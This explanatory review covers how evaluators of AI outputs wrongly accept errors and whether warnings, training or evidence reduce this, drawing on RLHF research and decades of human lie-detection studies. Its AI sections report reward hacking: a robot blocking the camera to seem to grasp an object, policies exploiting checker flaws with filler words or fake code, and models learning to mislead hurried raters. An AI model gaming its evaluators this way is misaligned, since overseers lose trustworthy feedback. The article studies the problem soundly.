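# Warning, training and assisting the people and models that judge AI outputs: does it stop wrong answers from being accepted?

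## How approval becomes a training signal, and how to tell a better evaluator from a stricter one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good output, such as a fair summary or a helpful answer, but people can usually recognise one. In newer versions, another AI model or an automatic checker does the judging. The evaluator, whether person, model or program, will sometimes approve a wrong output, and training then makes similar outputs more common. Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by warning evaluators, training them, giving them evidence or showing them criticism of the output. Such a measure succeeds if the evaluator approves fewer wrong outputs without simply approving less of everything, and if the improvement lasts when the model is trained further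 on the improved evaluator's judgements.

### The training loop

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. Software then fitted a reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour, to best explain those choices, and the robot practised to increase its score. The person spent less than an hour comparing clips, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

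Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with 40 contractors as raters. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score, which is higher for outputs the contractors would probably prefer. Third, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This third step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The team could collect new rankings of the latest policy's outputs and repeat the last two steps, but most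 of its comparisons came from policies that had only imitated the example answers, so the reward model learned mainly from outputs produced before any training for approval.

A language model can also give the verdict itself, without a reward model fitted to human ratings, and is then called a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a judge vote eight times on each solution to a mathematics problem and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. Where an answer key or a set of software tests exists, a program can check the output. The literature calls any such checker a verifier, including a model that compares answers with a key.

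In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers and the evaluator mistakenly accepts one. The accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training then makes answers like the accepted one more probable and answers like the other seven less so. If the evaluator had rejected all eight, the policy would have learned nothing from them. The calculation uses the evaluator's rewards and doesn't separately account for whether an answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026),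 a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, notes that the algorithm therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### From a single error to a habit

In the 2017 robot experiments, one robot already fooled its human evaluators. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

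Systematic errors can spread like this because they depend on some feature of the output, which the policy can learn to produce. If an evaluator's mistakes are random, the policy can't bring them about, and they mostly slow learning down. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted both kinds of error in an otherwise perfect checker of decimal sums and trained two small language models against it. One planted rule accepted wrong answers within a fixed relative distance of the right one. By about step 50 of training, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. The policy had shifted its wrong answers to within that distance, and true accuracy stopped improving.

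Another rule accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write fake code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy rose after a delay.

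These were toy errors on easy sums, so they establish a mechanism but give little evidence of how often real evaluators fail this way. The policy also has to find a flaw by chance before training can reinforce it.

The problem is generally called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They define it as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward, whether or not there is any intent to deceive. The paper calls a stand-in unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true score. It proves that this condition is extremely demanding, because across all policies that choose with some randomness, it holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant.

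*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developers want, such as a correct answer, and usually takes experts with unlimited time to establish. The human reward is what raters give after a few minutes. The proxy reward is the score from a reward model or similar substitute, and it carries over the raters' weaknesses. Hacking can start in the gap between the oracle and human rewards or in the gap between the human and proxy rewards. If hurried raters fall for confident rhetoric, a model fitted to their ratings will probably score rhetoric highly, and a policy that exploits the score will mislead the raters as well. A reward model that is accurate on average over the comparisons used to fit it gives only partial protection, because optimization can concentrate on the outputs where its error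 is large, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

### Four outcomes, two error rates

An output is right or wrong, and the evaluator accepts or rejects it, which leaves four possibilities.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

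An evaluator's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right outputs it rejects. Many AI papers call these the false positive and false negative rates. The labels are swapped in studies that treat catching an error as the "positive" result, where a "false alarm" is a false rejection. An evaluator with a low false acceptance rate can still accept mostly wrong outputs if nearly all the outputs it judges are wrong.

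Take 100 invented outputs, 60 right and 40 wrong, and three raters who each judge all of them.

| Rater | Right outputs accepted (of 60) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 40) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Strict | 40 | 8 | 72 |
| Sharp | 54 | 8 | 86 |

Suppose a warning turns the lenient rater into the strict one. Its false acceptance rate falls from 50% to 20%, but it now rejects 20 right outputs instead of 6 and makes slightly more mistakes overall. It rejects outputs more readily but, unlike the sharp rater, has not become better at seeing which ones are wrong.

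Signal detection theory, which studies how observers pick signals out of noise, quantifies this. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart right and wrong outputs look to the evaluator. Response bias, or the criterion c, measures where the evaluator draws the line between them. To calculate d′, the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs are each converted into a position on a bell curve, and the second is subtracted from the first. The lenient rater's rates of 90% and 50% become 1.28 and 0, so d′ is 1.28. The strict rater's 67% and 20% become 0.43 and −0.84, so d′ is 1.27, almost the same. The sharp rater's d′ is 2.12.

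Real evaluators do shift in this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models check another AI assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The study varied how thoroughly the assistant's checking was described and whether each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But longer descriptions made some models reject more recommendations overall, and the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Someone who counted only the errors caught would have rated that model close to perfect. Labelling the reviews cut false rejections sharply but did not eliminate them. The shift towards rejecting more was concentrated in the three open-weight models, and the two frontier models hardly changed.

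Instructions can have a similar effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) covers 13 models and the standing instructions developers give them. Leaving other factors aside, the type of instruction accounted for about 29% of the variation in the criterion and 8% of the variation in discrimination. How to interpret experiments that warn people before they judge possible lies depends on the same distinction.

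Strictness can still help in training, because a false acceptance reinforces wrong behaviour, whereas a false rejection mostly withholds a reward and slows learning. Gupta and Joshi use a measure, J, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. When errors are random, J sets the strength of the learning signal. J is 0.40 for the lenient rater, 0.47 for the strict one and 0.70 for the sharp one, so being stricter strengthens the signal a little even if the rater is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When errors are systematic, being stricter may not help at all. A rater who becomes stricter overall but still trusts a confident tone will reject more plainly written right answers and go on accepting confident wrong ones, which strengthens the policy's incentive to sound confident.

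### The static test and the dynamic test

In a static test, researchers take a fixed set of outputs whose correctness they know, have evaluators judge them with and without the warning, training or evidence, and see whether the false acceptance rate falls. They also need to measure the false rejection rate, because an evaluator who has only become stricter will accept fewer wrong outputs too.

In a dynamic test, the policy trains against the changed evaluator. Researchers sample the policy's new outputs during training and compare the evaluator's verdicts with a source of truth that plays no part in the reward, to see whether false acceptance stays down. Kenton and colleagues ran such a test on mathematics problems, with the answer key hidden from training. They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single number calculated from all four cells of the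 table, and counted a fall in it as reward hacking.

A judge that does well in static tests can still be a poor one to train against. Egashira and colleagues halved their rule for accepting near misses, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. The halved rule accepts strictly fewer wrong answers and would win any static comparison with the original, but it led to worse training outcomes, apparently because it pushed the policy steadily towards guessing too high or too low. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) point out in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that static probes show what a judge accepts, not what a policy will find. In their runs, a judge's static accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it.

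Outputs can also get harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The comparison involved no reinforcement learning, so it only suggests what might happen as a policy improves.

A static test may well still catch a very poor evaluator, even if it can't show that an evaluator is safe. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes a small pilot in which judges decided which candidate changes to keep during an optimization process. A judge that had failed an offline screen accepted harmful candidates at rates of 33% on factual questions and 50% on mathematics, while one that had passed accepted none.

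Most studies run only the static test. Almost every verifier error rate in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from a fixed set of outputs, and only seven of the 58 studies tried a defence against exploitable false acceptances inside reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. This is probably partly because a dynamic test needs a full training run, preferably with a second run against the unchanged evaluator. It also needs a trustworthy answer key, which is why so much of this work uses mathematics and code, although developers most need human or model evaluators where no key exists. A dynamic test can also stop too early. In two of the surveyed studies, the training reward and the true reward diverged at around step 250 in one and step 450 in the other, so a run of 200 steps would have missed both.

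## What a warning does to people who judge lies

Researchers who study lying were warning evaluators decades before anyone trained a language model on human ratings. In a typical experiment, some speakers lie and others tell the truth. The experimenters lead some receivers to expect deception, and every receiver then decides who is honest. When the speakers appear on video, the test is static because they can't react to a receiver's suspicion. In live interviews speakers can notice suspicion, as Burgoon, Buller and colleagues found in *Interpersonal Deception*.

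### Truth bias and the truth default

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, summarized research on 4,435 people's attempts to deceive 24,483 others. Average accuracy across studies was just under 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Timothy Levine notes in *Deception and Deception Detection*, an overview of his three decades of work, that the results of individual studies cluster tightly around that average.

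Receivers also tend to believe what they are told. Levine measures truth bias as the share of all messages that people judge to be honest, and in his own research it has always been above one half. As a result, people are right about truths more often than about lies, which he and his colleagues call the veracity effect. For example, a hypothetical receiver who believes 70% of honest speakers and 62% of liars is right about 70% of the truths and 38% of the lies. If half of the messages are lies, her overall accuracy is 54%, but her false acceptance rate is 62%.

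Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, offered the explanation that people usually presume a statement is honest without weighing it up, and don't consider that it might be a lie until something prompts them to. Levine considers this presumption adaptive because most communication is honest and the presumption keeps it efficient, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of psychology laboratories, where researchers often have assistants pose as fellow participants. The real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy at spotting this deception is close to zero, whereas the 54% comes from people whom researchers have already asked to judge honesty.

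Experiments on warnings usually compare people who are already somewhat alert to lies with people who are more alert. A paid rater who has to say whether an AI model's answer is correct is probably also somewhat alert to errors before any warning.

Chris Street's rival account, the adaptive lie detector, treats truth bias as an educated guess. Someone who has no good clues about a particular message relies on the knowledge that most people are honest. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compared the two theories and found that they make many of the same predictions about behaviour. A warning prompts people to consider deception in Levine's account, while in Street's it presumably changes how likely they think deception is before they assess the message. A general warning gives them no new evidence about the message itself in either account.

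### What the suspicion experiments found

*When lovers become leery* (McCornack and Levine, 1990) tested whether telling people to expect deception could counteract truth bias. The study of 107 unmarried couples examined both suspicion aroused by the situation and "generalized communicative suspicion", a person's standing tendency to doubt what others say. Both affected accuracy, and under certain conditions aroused suspicion substantially improved people's ability to detect a partner's deception. The warning reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it.

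McCornack and Levine thought that there might be an optimal level of suspicion. This is plausible, because someone who is too trusting will miss lies and someone who is too suspicious will disbelieve honest people, so overall accuracy could peak somewhere in between.

Levine now interprets the 1990 findings differently. About a decade later, Hee Sun Park came up with the idea behind the veracity effect, which led the group to look at truths and lies separately. Levine holds that suspicion raises accuracy on lies and lowers it on truths, and that the gains and losses average out. On this view, receivers can catch more lies without getting any better at telling lies from truths.

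Rachel Kim and Levine tested the two ideas against each other in 2011. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 people, who judged videotaped interviews in which the speakers denied cheating. If there were an optimal level of suspicion, accuracy should have peaked at the moderate level. If suspicion only makes people more inclined to disbelieve, accuracy on lies should have risen with suspicion while accuracy on truths fell. The results fitted the second prediction better.

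Other experiments mostly point the same way, though not all of them do. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, reviewed this literature before running experiments of their own:

- Millar and Millar (1997) found the same opposing effects as Kim and Levine, with suspicion lowering accuracy on truths and raising it on lies.
- Hubbell, Mitchell and Gee (2001), who studied the timing of suspicion and how much the outcome mattered to the receiver, found that suspicion reduced truth bias.
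- Toris and DePaulo (1985) found little or no effect of suspicion on accuracy.
- Stiff and colleagues (1992) found that suspicion reduced truth bias but had little or no effect on accuracy.
- Burgoon and colleagues (1994) found that suspicion made experts less accurate but not novices.
- Levine, Park and McCornack (1999) found that suspicion raised accuracy on lies, while accuracy on truths was highest at a moderate level of suspicion.

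Stel and colleagues suggest that some studies found no effect on accuracy because they didn't analyse truths and lies separately. Combining the two would produce the result that Stiff and colleagues found if suspicion shifted the receivers' criterion towards disbelief without changing d′.

The 1999 result is the best remaining support for an optimal level, but that support is limited because accuracy peaked only on truths. The result also conflicts with the steady decline that Millar and Millar, and later Kim and Levine, found.

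A less direct measure gave a similar result. In *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, participants rated how much they liked each speaker, in one phase without a forewarning and in another with one. They liked liars a little less than truth-tellers (average ratings of 4.71 and 5.07). When forewarned, they liked speakers in general about 0.25 points less, but the gap between liars and truth-tellers didn't change significantly (p = 0.109).

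### Police investigators and false confessions

The experiments above made people suspicious in general terms. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) told people exactly what share of the statements was false.

The researchers recruited male prison inmates in Massachusetts and recorded each of them twice, once confessing to the crime he was in prison for and once making up a confession to the previous inmate's crime, based on a one- or two-sentence description of it. The final tape showed ten different men, five confessing truthfully and five falsely, to crimes such as burglary and armed robbery.

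In the first experiment, 61 students and 57 police investigators watched or listened to the confessions, knowing only that some were true and others false. Investigators were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% for students, but the investigators were more confident. Investigators accepted 67.1% of the false confessions and students accepted 46.1%, while the two groups accepted true confessions at nearly the same rate.

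The police tended to judge confessions true, whereas in earlier studies they had tended to judge suspects' denials false. Kassin and colleagues concluded that investigators lean towards presuming guilt rather than towards disbelieving suspects, so they can look gullible or suspicious depending on what the suspect claims. Investigators with more years of service accepted more of the false confessions.

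The investigators may have relied on expectations that were reasonable in their work but wrong for this test, since real confessions are presumably false much less than half the time. In the second experiment, Kassin and colleagues therefore told 20 new investigators and 21 new students that "half are true and half are false." Everyone watched the video version. Here is how they compared with the people who had watched the same video in the first experiment.

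| Judges | True confessions accepted | False confessions accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, not told the share | 57.9% | 73.6% | 42.1% |
| Investigators, told half were false | 50.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% |
| Students, not told the share | 55.9% | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| Students, told half were false | 53.3% | 45.7% | 53.8% |

The investigators' bias disappeared. They accepted about half of the confessions, as the instruction implied they should, and the fall in their false acceptance rate was statistically significant. It is less clear whether they became more accurate. Kassin and colleagues call them "somewhat more accurate" at one point but conclude overall that the instruction didn't raise accuracy. Investigators given the instruction scored six points higher than the others but still just under 50%, and neither group's score was statistically distinguishable from guessing.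 The instructed investigators still accepted false confessions slightly more often than true ones.

The investigators' results were close to chance. They had stopped favouring guilt but hadn't found a better basis for their judgments. They were still more confident than the students, averaging 7.03 on a ten-point scale against 5.74.

The comparison is between two separate experiments with different investigators, 28 in one and 20 in the other, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Ten confessions is also a small sample of speakers, and inmates may be unusually practised liars.

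Removing the picture had a different effect from the instruction. In the first experiment, people who only heard the confessions accepted more of the true ones than people who watched the video (69.8% against 56.9%) and fewer of the false ones (51.3% against 62.0%). They discriminated better, with no significant change in response bias. Audio alone probably removed distracting cues such as posture and gaze, whereas telling people the share of lies left those cues in place and changed how often people thought they should say "false".

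### When a warning helps and when it harms

The confession study used equal numbers of truths and lies. Hee Sun Park and Levine published a formula in 2001 that shows how much depends on this choice:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

The investigators who watched videos can serve as the unwarned and warned judges. Without the instruction, they correctly judged 57.9% of true confessions and 26.4% of false ones (they accepted the other 73.6%). With it, they correctly judged 50.0% of true confessions and 47.0% of false ones.

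| Share of false confessions | Unwarned investigators | Warned investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 57.9 + 0.5 × 26.4 = 42.2% | 0.5 × 50.0 + 0.5 × 47.0 = 48.5% |
| 10% | 0.9 × 57.9 + 0.1 × 26.4 = 54.8% | 0.9 × 50.0 + 0.1 × 47.0 = 49.7% |

The same warning raised accuracy on false confessions by 20.6 points and lowered it on true ones by 7.9. It therefore raises overall accuracy by about six points when half of the confessions are false, but lowers it by about five when one in ten is. A warning of this kind improves overall accuracy only if the share of lies is greater than the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here is 7.9 / 28.5, or about 28%.

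This also explains why suspicion so often seems to make no difference. Suppose a warning makes the invented receiver from earlier ten points better on lies and ten points worse on truths, so that she is now right about 48% of lies and 60% of truths. Experimenters usually use equal numbers of each, so she would still score 54% and the experiment would find no effect. The warning would lower her score from 66.8% to 58.8% if only one message in ten were a lie, and raise it from 41.2% to 49.2% if nine in ten were.

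Overall accuracy is a poor guide if one kind of error is worse than the other. If 100 of 1,000 confessions were false, a judge who believed them all would be right 90% of the time but catch no lies. With the same 1,000 confessions, the warned investigators would accept about 21 fewer false ones than the unwarned investigators and reject about 71 more true ones. Someone who thinks accepting a false confession is at least four times as bad as rejecting a true one would still want the warning.

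The calculation assumes that judges' accuracy on truths and on lies stays the same when the share of lies changes. Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes tested the formula in 2006 and reported that overall accuracy follows the straight line it predicts. But it's less clear that a warning would have the same effect in a different setting. If only a tenth of the confessions had been false, a warning that half were false would have been untrue, and an accurate warning might well have left the investigators' bias in place or strengthened it.

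The same arithmetic applies to people who rate AI outputs, with wrong answers in place of lies. In the earlier example of the lenient rater who became strict, the break-even point was about 44% wrong outputs. Only 40% were wrong, so the stricter rater made more mistakes overall. The share of wrong outputs changes as the model improves during training, so a warning that raises a rater's accuracy at the start could lower it later. A developer might still accept some loss of accuracy to reduce false acceptances, because of the harm these do in training.

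### The dispute over distrust

In experiments by Stel and colleagues, distrust made people perform worse than chance, rating honest speakers as more deceitful than liars. A shift in bias can't explain this result.

In the first experiment, 93 students watched eight videos of people denying that they had stolen $100. Half of the speakers were lying. Some students had to squint while watching, which was meant to create distrust, and others had to open their eyes wide, which was meant to create trust. The students then rated each speaker's deceitfulness from 1 to 7. The wide-eyed students could tell liars from truth-tellers, giving liars an average of 4.22 and truth-tellers 3.27. The squinting students rated truth-tellers as more deceitful, giving them an average of 4.15 and liars 3.27.

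In the second experiment, 54 students, including a control group given no instruction about their eyes, each watched one silent clip. Squinting students again rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 5.31 to 3.19. The wide-eyed and control groups showed no reliable difference. Stel and colleagues think that distrust makes people deliberate and that deliberation leads them to use mistaken beliefs about how liars behave, such as that liars avoid eye contact. Squinting students who had watched an honest speaker mentioned more of these false signs, which accounted for part of the effect.

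Levine agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognizing honesty, but he doesn't accept the explanation. Relying on signs like gaze aversion, which are nearly useless, should lower accuracy only to chance. To do much worse than chance, people would need to rely on a sign that reliably misled them, or to judge an unusual set of speakers. Levine has found that some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere, and that judges tend to agree about them. A study with only a few speakers could easily include too many such people. He also points out that in hundreds of earlier results, people were slightly better than chance and more accurate on truths than on lies.

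Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, replied that the people in those earlier studies had not been made distrustful. They distinguish suspicion, which is being unsure of someone's motives, from distrust, which is expecting those motives to be bad. They add that liars tend to move their hands less, so one of the false signs, frequent hand movement, suggests honesty rather than lying, and that 27.8% of the participants mentioned hand movements. Both sides cite a 2005 training study by Levine and colleagues. Levine cites it as evidence that looking for the wrong signs doesn't push accuracy below chance, while Stel and van Dijk cite it as a case where accuracy did fall below chance.

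Levine's objection about speakers is strongest against the second experiment, which had roughly nine students for each combination of instruction and type of speaker. It is less convincing against the first, because the squinting and wide-eyed students saw the same eight speakers, and only the squinting students saw more deceit in the truth-tellers than in the liars. But it isn't clear that squinting created distrust in that experiment. On average, the two groups saw equal amounts of deceit, and the questions about trusting the speakers were too unreliable for Stel and colleagues to use. The main evidence that squinting creates distrust is a pilot study with 24 people. The reversal is interesting but needs repeating with many more speakers, and we can learn little from it about what an ordinary verbal warning does.

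### Suspicious people and suspicious situations

Some people are more suspicious than others before anyone warns them, but two studies found that they weren't more accurate judges. In Carter and Weber's 2010 study, which used eight videos of simulated job interviews, the more trusting participants were better at detecting lies. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports a later, larger replication that found no relationship between general trust and accuracy. More trusting people believed more of what they heard, whether or not it was true. Most of the warning experiments found the same pattern when they compared instructions instead of people.

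In *Examination of the role of dispositional and state suspicion in deceptive ratings*, Takiguchi and Kikutani (2025) studied both people's general tendency to be suspicious and suspicion prompted by the situation. They told some of their 260 participants that the speakers might have committed a crime, and had them read an account of young adults who posed as financial officials and swapped an elderly woman's cash card for a fake. Participants watched up to five videos of each speaker, rated how deceptive the speaker seemed and then gave a verdict.

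People with a suspicious disposition thought the speakers seemed more deceptive, but they didn't necessarily call more of them liars. The effect of disposition appeared mainly among participants who hadn't heard about the crime, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. If the difference is real, a warning would affect trusting people most, since suspicious people are already on their guard.

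More suspicious participants also gathered less information before deciding, which suggests that suspicion may not lead to checking. However, when Takiguchi and Kikutani analysed only the 106 participants who had judged one speaker truthful and the other deceptive, more and less suspicious people watched similar numbers of videos. Participants watched more videos before calling someone a liar than before calling someone honest, and this difference was clearest among those who had read about the crime. Suspicion that comes from the situation may therefore encourage people to look further in a way that a suspicious temperament doesn't, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two speakers and a subset of the participants.

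What people are suspicious about may matter more than how suspicious they are. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, roughly 300 people each rated a statement from 1 (fabricated) to 4 (true). The statements had high-, medium- and low-quality versions, as defined by criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), a checklist of features that psychologists associate with true accounts. People who were told nothing about motives rated all three versions about the same, between 3.38 and 3.42. People who learned that the speaker had a motive to lie rated the high-quality version 3.32, the medium one 2.65 and the low one 2.48.

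The receivers who were told about a motive hardly marked down the best version. If they had only become stricter, they would have marked down all three versions by about the same amount, so the information seems to have made them pay attention to content they would otherwise have ignored. This doesn't show that they became better at detecting lies, because honest people can give poor accounts and practised liars detailed ones.

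## How liars respond when they sense suspicion

In interpersonal deception theory, published in full in 1996, the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon treat a lie as an exchange that both people shape while they talk. They built the theory around the difference between live speakers, who can respond to a receiver's doubts, and recorded ones, who can't. If they are right, experiments with recorded speakers could misjudge what a warning achieves, because a live liar may become more careful when the receiver is suspicious.

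### Moves and countermoves

The theory is a set of propositions about what happens before, during and after a deceptive exchange. Its account of suspicion has four steps:

1. The receiver becomes suspicious and shows it, on purpose or not, through questions, tone or posture.
2. The speaker notices the suspicion.
3. The speaker adjusts what they say and how they say it.
4. The receiver judges the adjusted message, and the receiver's reaction gives the speaker something new to respond to.

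In 1994, Burgoon and Buller compared the exchange between a liar and a suspicious listener to "a game of moves and countermoves". A liar can control information by answering briefly or vaguely, since a half-truth is harder to catch than a complete fabrication. A liar can also hold back from the conversation, or try to reduce suspicion by staying poised and friendly. Liars may involuntarily fidget, speak in a higher voice or stumble over words, which researchers call leakage.

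In the theory, suspicion increases both the deliberate adjustments and the leakage. A liar who senses doubt may therefore become more convincing, or may try so hard that they seem stiff and unnatural. Burgoon and Buller treated which of these happens as an open question because earlier studies had conflicting results. Honest people may also change their manner when they sense doubt.

The theory is hard to refute because either outcome fits it. Bella DePaulo and two colleagues also objected that it describes how deceptive exchanges unfold but offers no central mechanism to explain them.

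### What speakers changed in live interviews

*The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers* (Buller, Comstock and colleagues, 1989) analysed 148 short interviews between students. The speakers answered true-or-false questions from a personality questionnaire, and the experimenters had told about half the speakers to lie. For the first minute, the interviewers asked only for answers. Half the interviewers then began to ask why the speaker had given each one. The interviewers didn't know that anyone might be lying.

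Follow-up questions changed how both liars and truth-tellers behaved. In the 15 seconds before these questions began, truth-tellers spoke for an average of 2.2 seconds and liars for 1.5. In the next 15 seconds, truth-tellers spoke for 9.4 seconds and liars for 7.1. Both groups also paused more and made more speech errors. Buller and colleagues thought that the liars were managing their behaviour, partly because only the liars' eye contact rose significantly. But average eye contact rose by almost the same amount in both groups, from 4.4 to 9.3 seconds for liars and from 5.5 to 10.3 for truth-tellers, so it is weak evidence that liars in particular were adapting.

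Two years later, Buller, Strzyzewski and Comstock varied suspicion and follow-up questions separately, using both friends and strangers. Suspicious interviewers asked questions that sounded less suspicious than other interviewers' questions, apparently to hide their doubts. Speakers noticed the suspicion anyway, especially when it came from a friend. Liars who noticed it masked signs of nervousness and behaved more pleasantly, more so when the interviewer asked follow-up questions. Detection did not improve with suspicion, follow-up questions or familiarity.

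This experiment gives the theory's chain its most direct support, but Levine and McCornack (2001) pointed out in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* that the links were weak. Follow-up questions alone didn't reliably make speakers feel that the interviewer suspected them, although questions with a more sceptical tone did. Feeling suspected correlated with changes in six behaviours, but no correlation was stronger than 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Speakers who felt suspected also took longer to answer, which tends to make people look dishonest.

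Burgoon and Buller's 1994 experiment had 120 pairs of students and three levels of suspicion. All interviewees answered the first five questions honestly, and then half of the interviewees lied. An assistant then walked through the next room as a signal to the interviewer. Interviewers in the high-suspicion group believed the signal meant their partner had lied on one of the questions. Afterwards, interviewers rated how nervous their partner had seemed, with higher numbers meaning more nervous.

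| Interviewee | No suspicion | Moderate suspicion | High suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, lying | 2.75 | 3.25 | 4.70 |
| Stranger, truthful | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.56 |
| Friend, lying | 4.04 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Friend, truthful | 2.83 | 2.95 | 3.50 |

High suspicion seems to have exposed lying strangers, who looked much more nervous than honest ones. Among friends it had the opposite effect, with liars looking slightly calmer than truth-tellers. If this pattern is real, the same suspicion can help a receiver detect one liar and mislead them about another. However, each average comes from only about ten pairs, and the combined test across several behaviours was not statistically significant (p = 0.080). The interviewers in the high-suspicion group also reported no more suspicion than those in the moderate group.

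Liars' manner also changed during the interview. Trained observers rated the liars as less relaxed than the truth-tellers early on (4.48 against 4.70), but two minutes later the groups were almost level (4.75 against 4.79). This fits the idea that liars improve their performance as they go, although they may just have calmed down. Interviewers still saw more deceit in the liars than in the truth-tellers (average ratings of 3.38 and 2.69).

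Together, the interviews moderately support the claim that suspicion changes how speakers behave. The evidence that these changes help liars is weaker. The 1991 finding that suspicion didn't improve detection could mean that liars adapted successfully, but it could also mean that suspicion gave receivers no better way to tell lies from truths.

### The probing effect

In the 1989 experiment, interviewers who asked follow-up questions rated speakers as more honest than interviewers who didn't (11.25 versus 10.19), and the increase didn't depend significantly on whether the speaker was lying. Levine and McCornack named this the probing effect. The effect was larger in the 1991 experiment, and it also occurs in people who only watch someone answer follow-up questions.

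At the end of the 1989 session, the experimenters told interviewers that speakers might have been lying and asked for a simple verdict on each one. Asking follow-up questions made no difference to these verdicts. The warning may have cancelled the effect of asking questions, or a choice between "truth" and "lie" may have been too coarse to reveal it. Interviewers who asked why also heard explanations, while the others heard little more than "true" or "false", so the extra content could have made speakers more believable.

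Buller and his colleagues explained the effect by adaptation: speakers take questions as a sign of suspicion and try harder to look honest, and receivers believe the improved performance. The idea goes back to a 1986 experiment by James Stiff and Gerald Miller, who filmed people answering friendly or suspicious follow-up questions. They replaced the questions on the soundtrack with neutral ones and showed the films to new viewers. The viewers rated people who had faced suspicious questions as slightly more truthful (a correlation of 0.14). Because the viewers couldn't hear the original questions, the difference must have come from the speakers' behaviour, unless it was chance.

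Levine and McCornack objected that speakers mostly changed in ways that should have made them look less honest. Across the earlier studies, they counted nine effects of follow-up questions on six behaviours that affect whether people think someone is lying: gaze, posture shifts, delays before answering, speech errors, hesitations and pitch. Six of the nine effects were of this kind. More pauses and speech errors, for instance, usually count against a speaker. Only one of the five studies they reviewed produced changes that generally fitted the adaptation explanation.

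They then designed an experiment in which adaptation couldn't operate. They filmed students defending true and false answers to an attitude questionnaire, and the interviewer always asked the same neutral follow-up question. From these films they chose eight speakers, four lying and four truthful, and made four versions of the tape:

- The neutral version kept the original question, which asked the speaker to say a little more about the answer.
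- In the negative version, the interviewer first said that he didn't think the speaker had really given that answer on the questionnaire.
- In the positive version, the interviewer first said that the answer sounded reasonable.
- The fourth version cut the question and joined the two parts of the speaker's reply together.

The speakers' words and gestures were therefore the same in every version, but the 337 viewers rated speakers as more honest when they heard a follow-up question. This suggests that the probing effect doesn't come only from changes in speakers' behaviour.

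Levine and McCornack had also considered whether questioning makes receivers more confident in their judgment, and so more trusting. The results didn't support this either. They preferred a third explanation, that people use a rule of thumb and find an answer more credible simply because it was questioned. They ran two further experiments to test this. One with 136 people gave ambiguous results, and one with 143 people supported the explanation.

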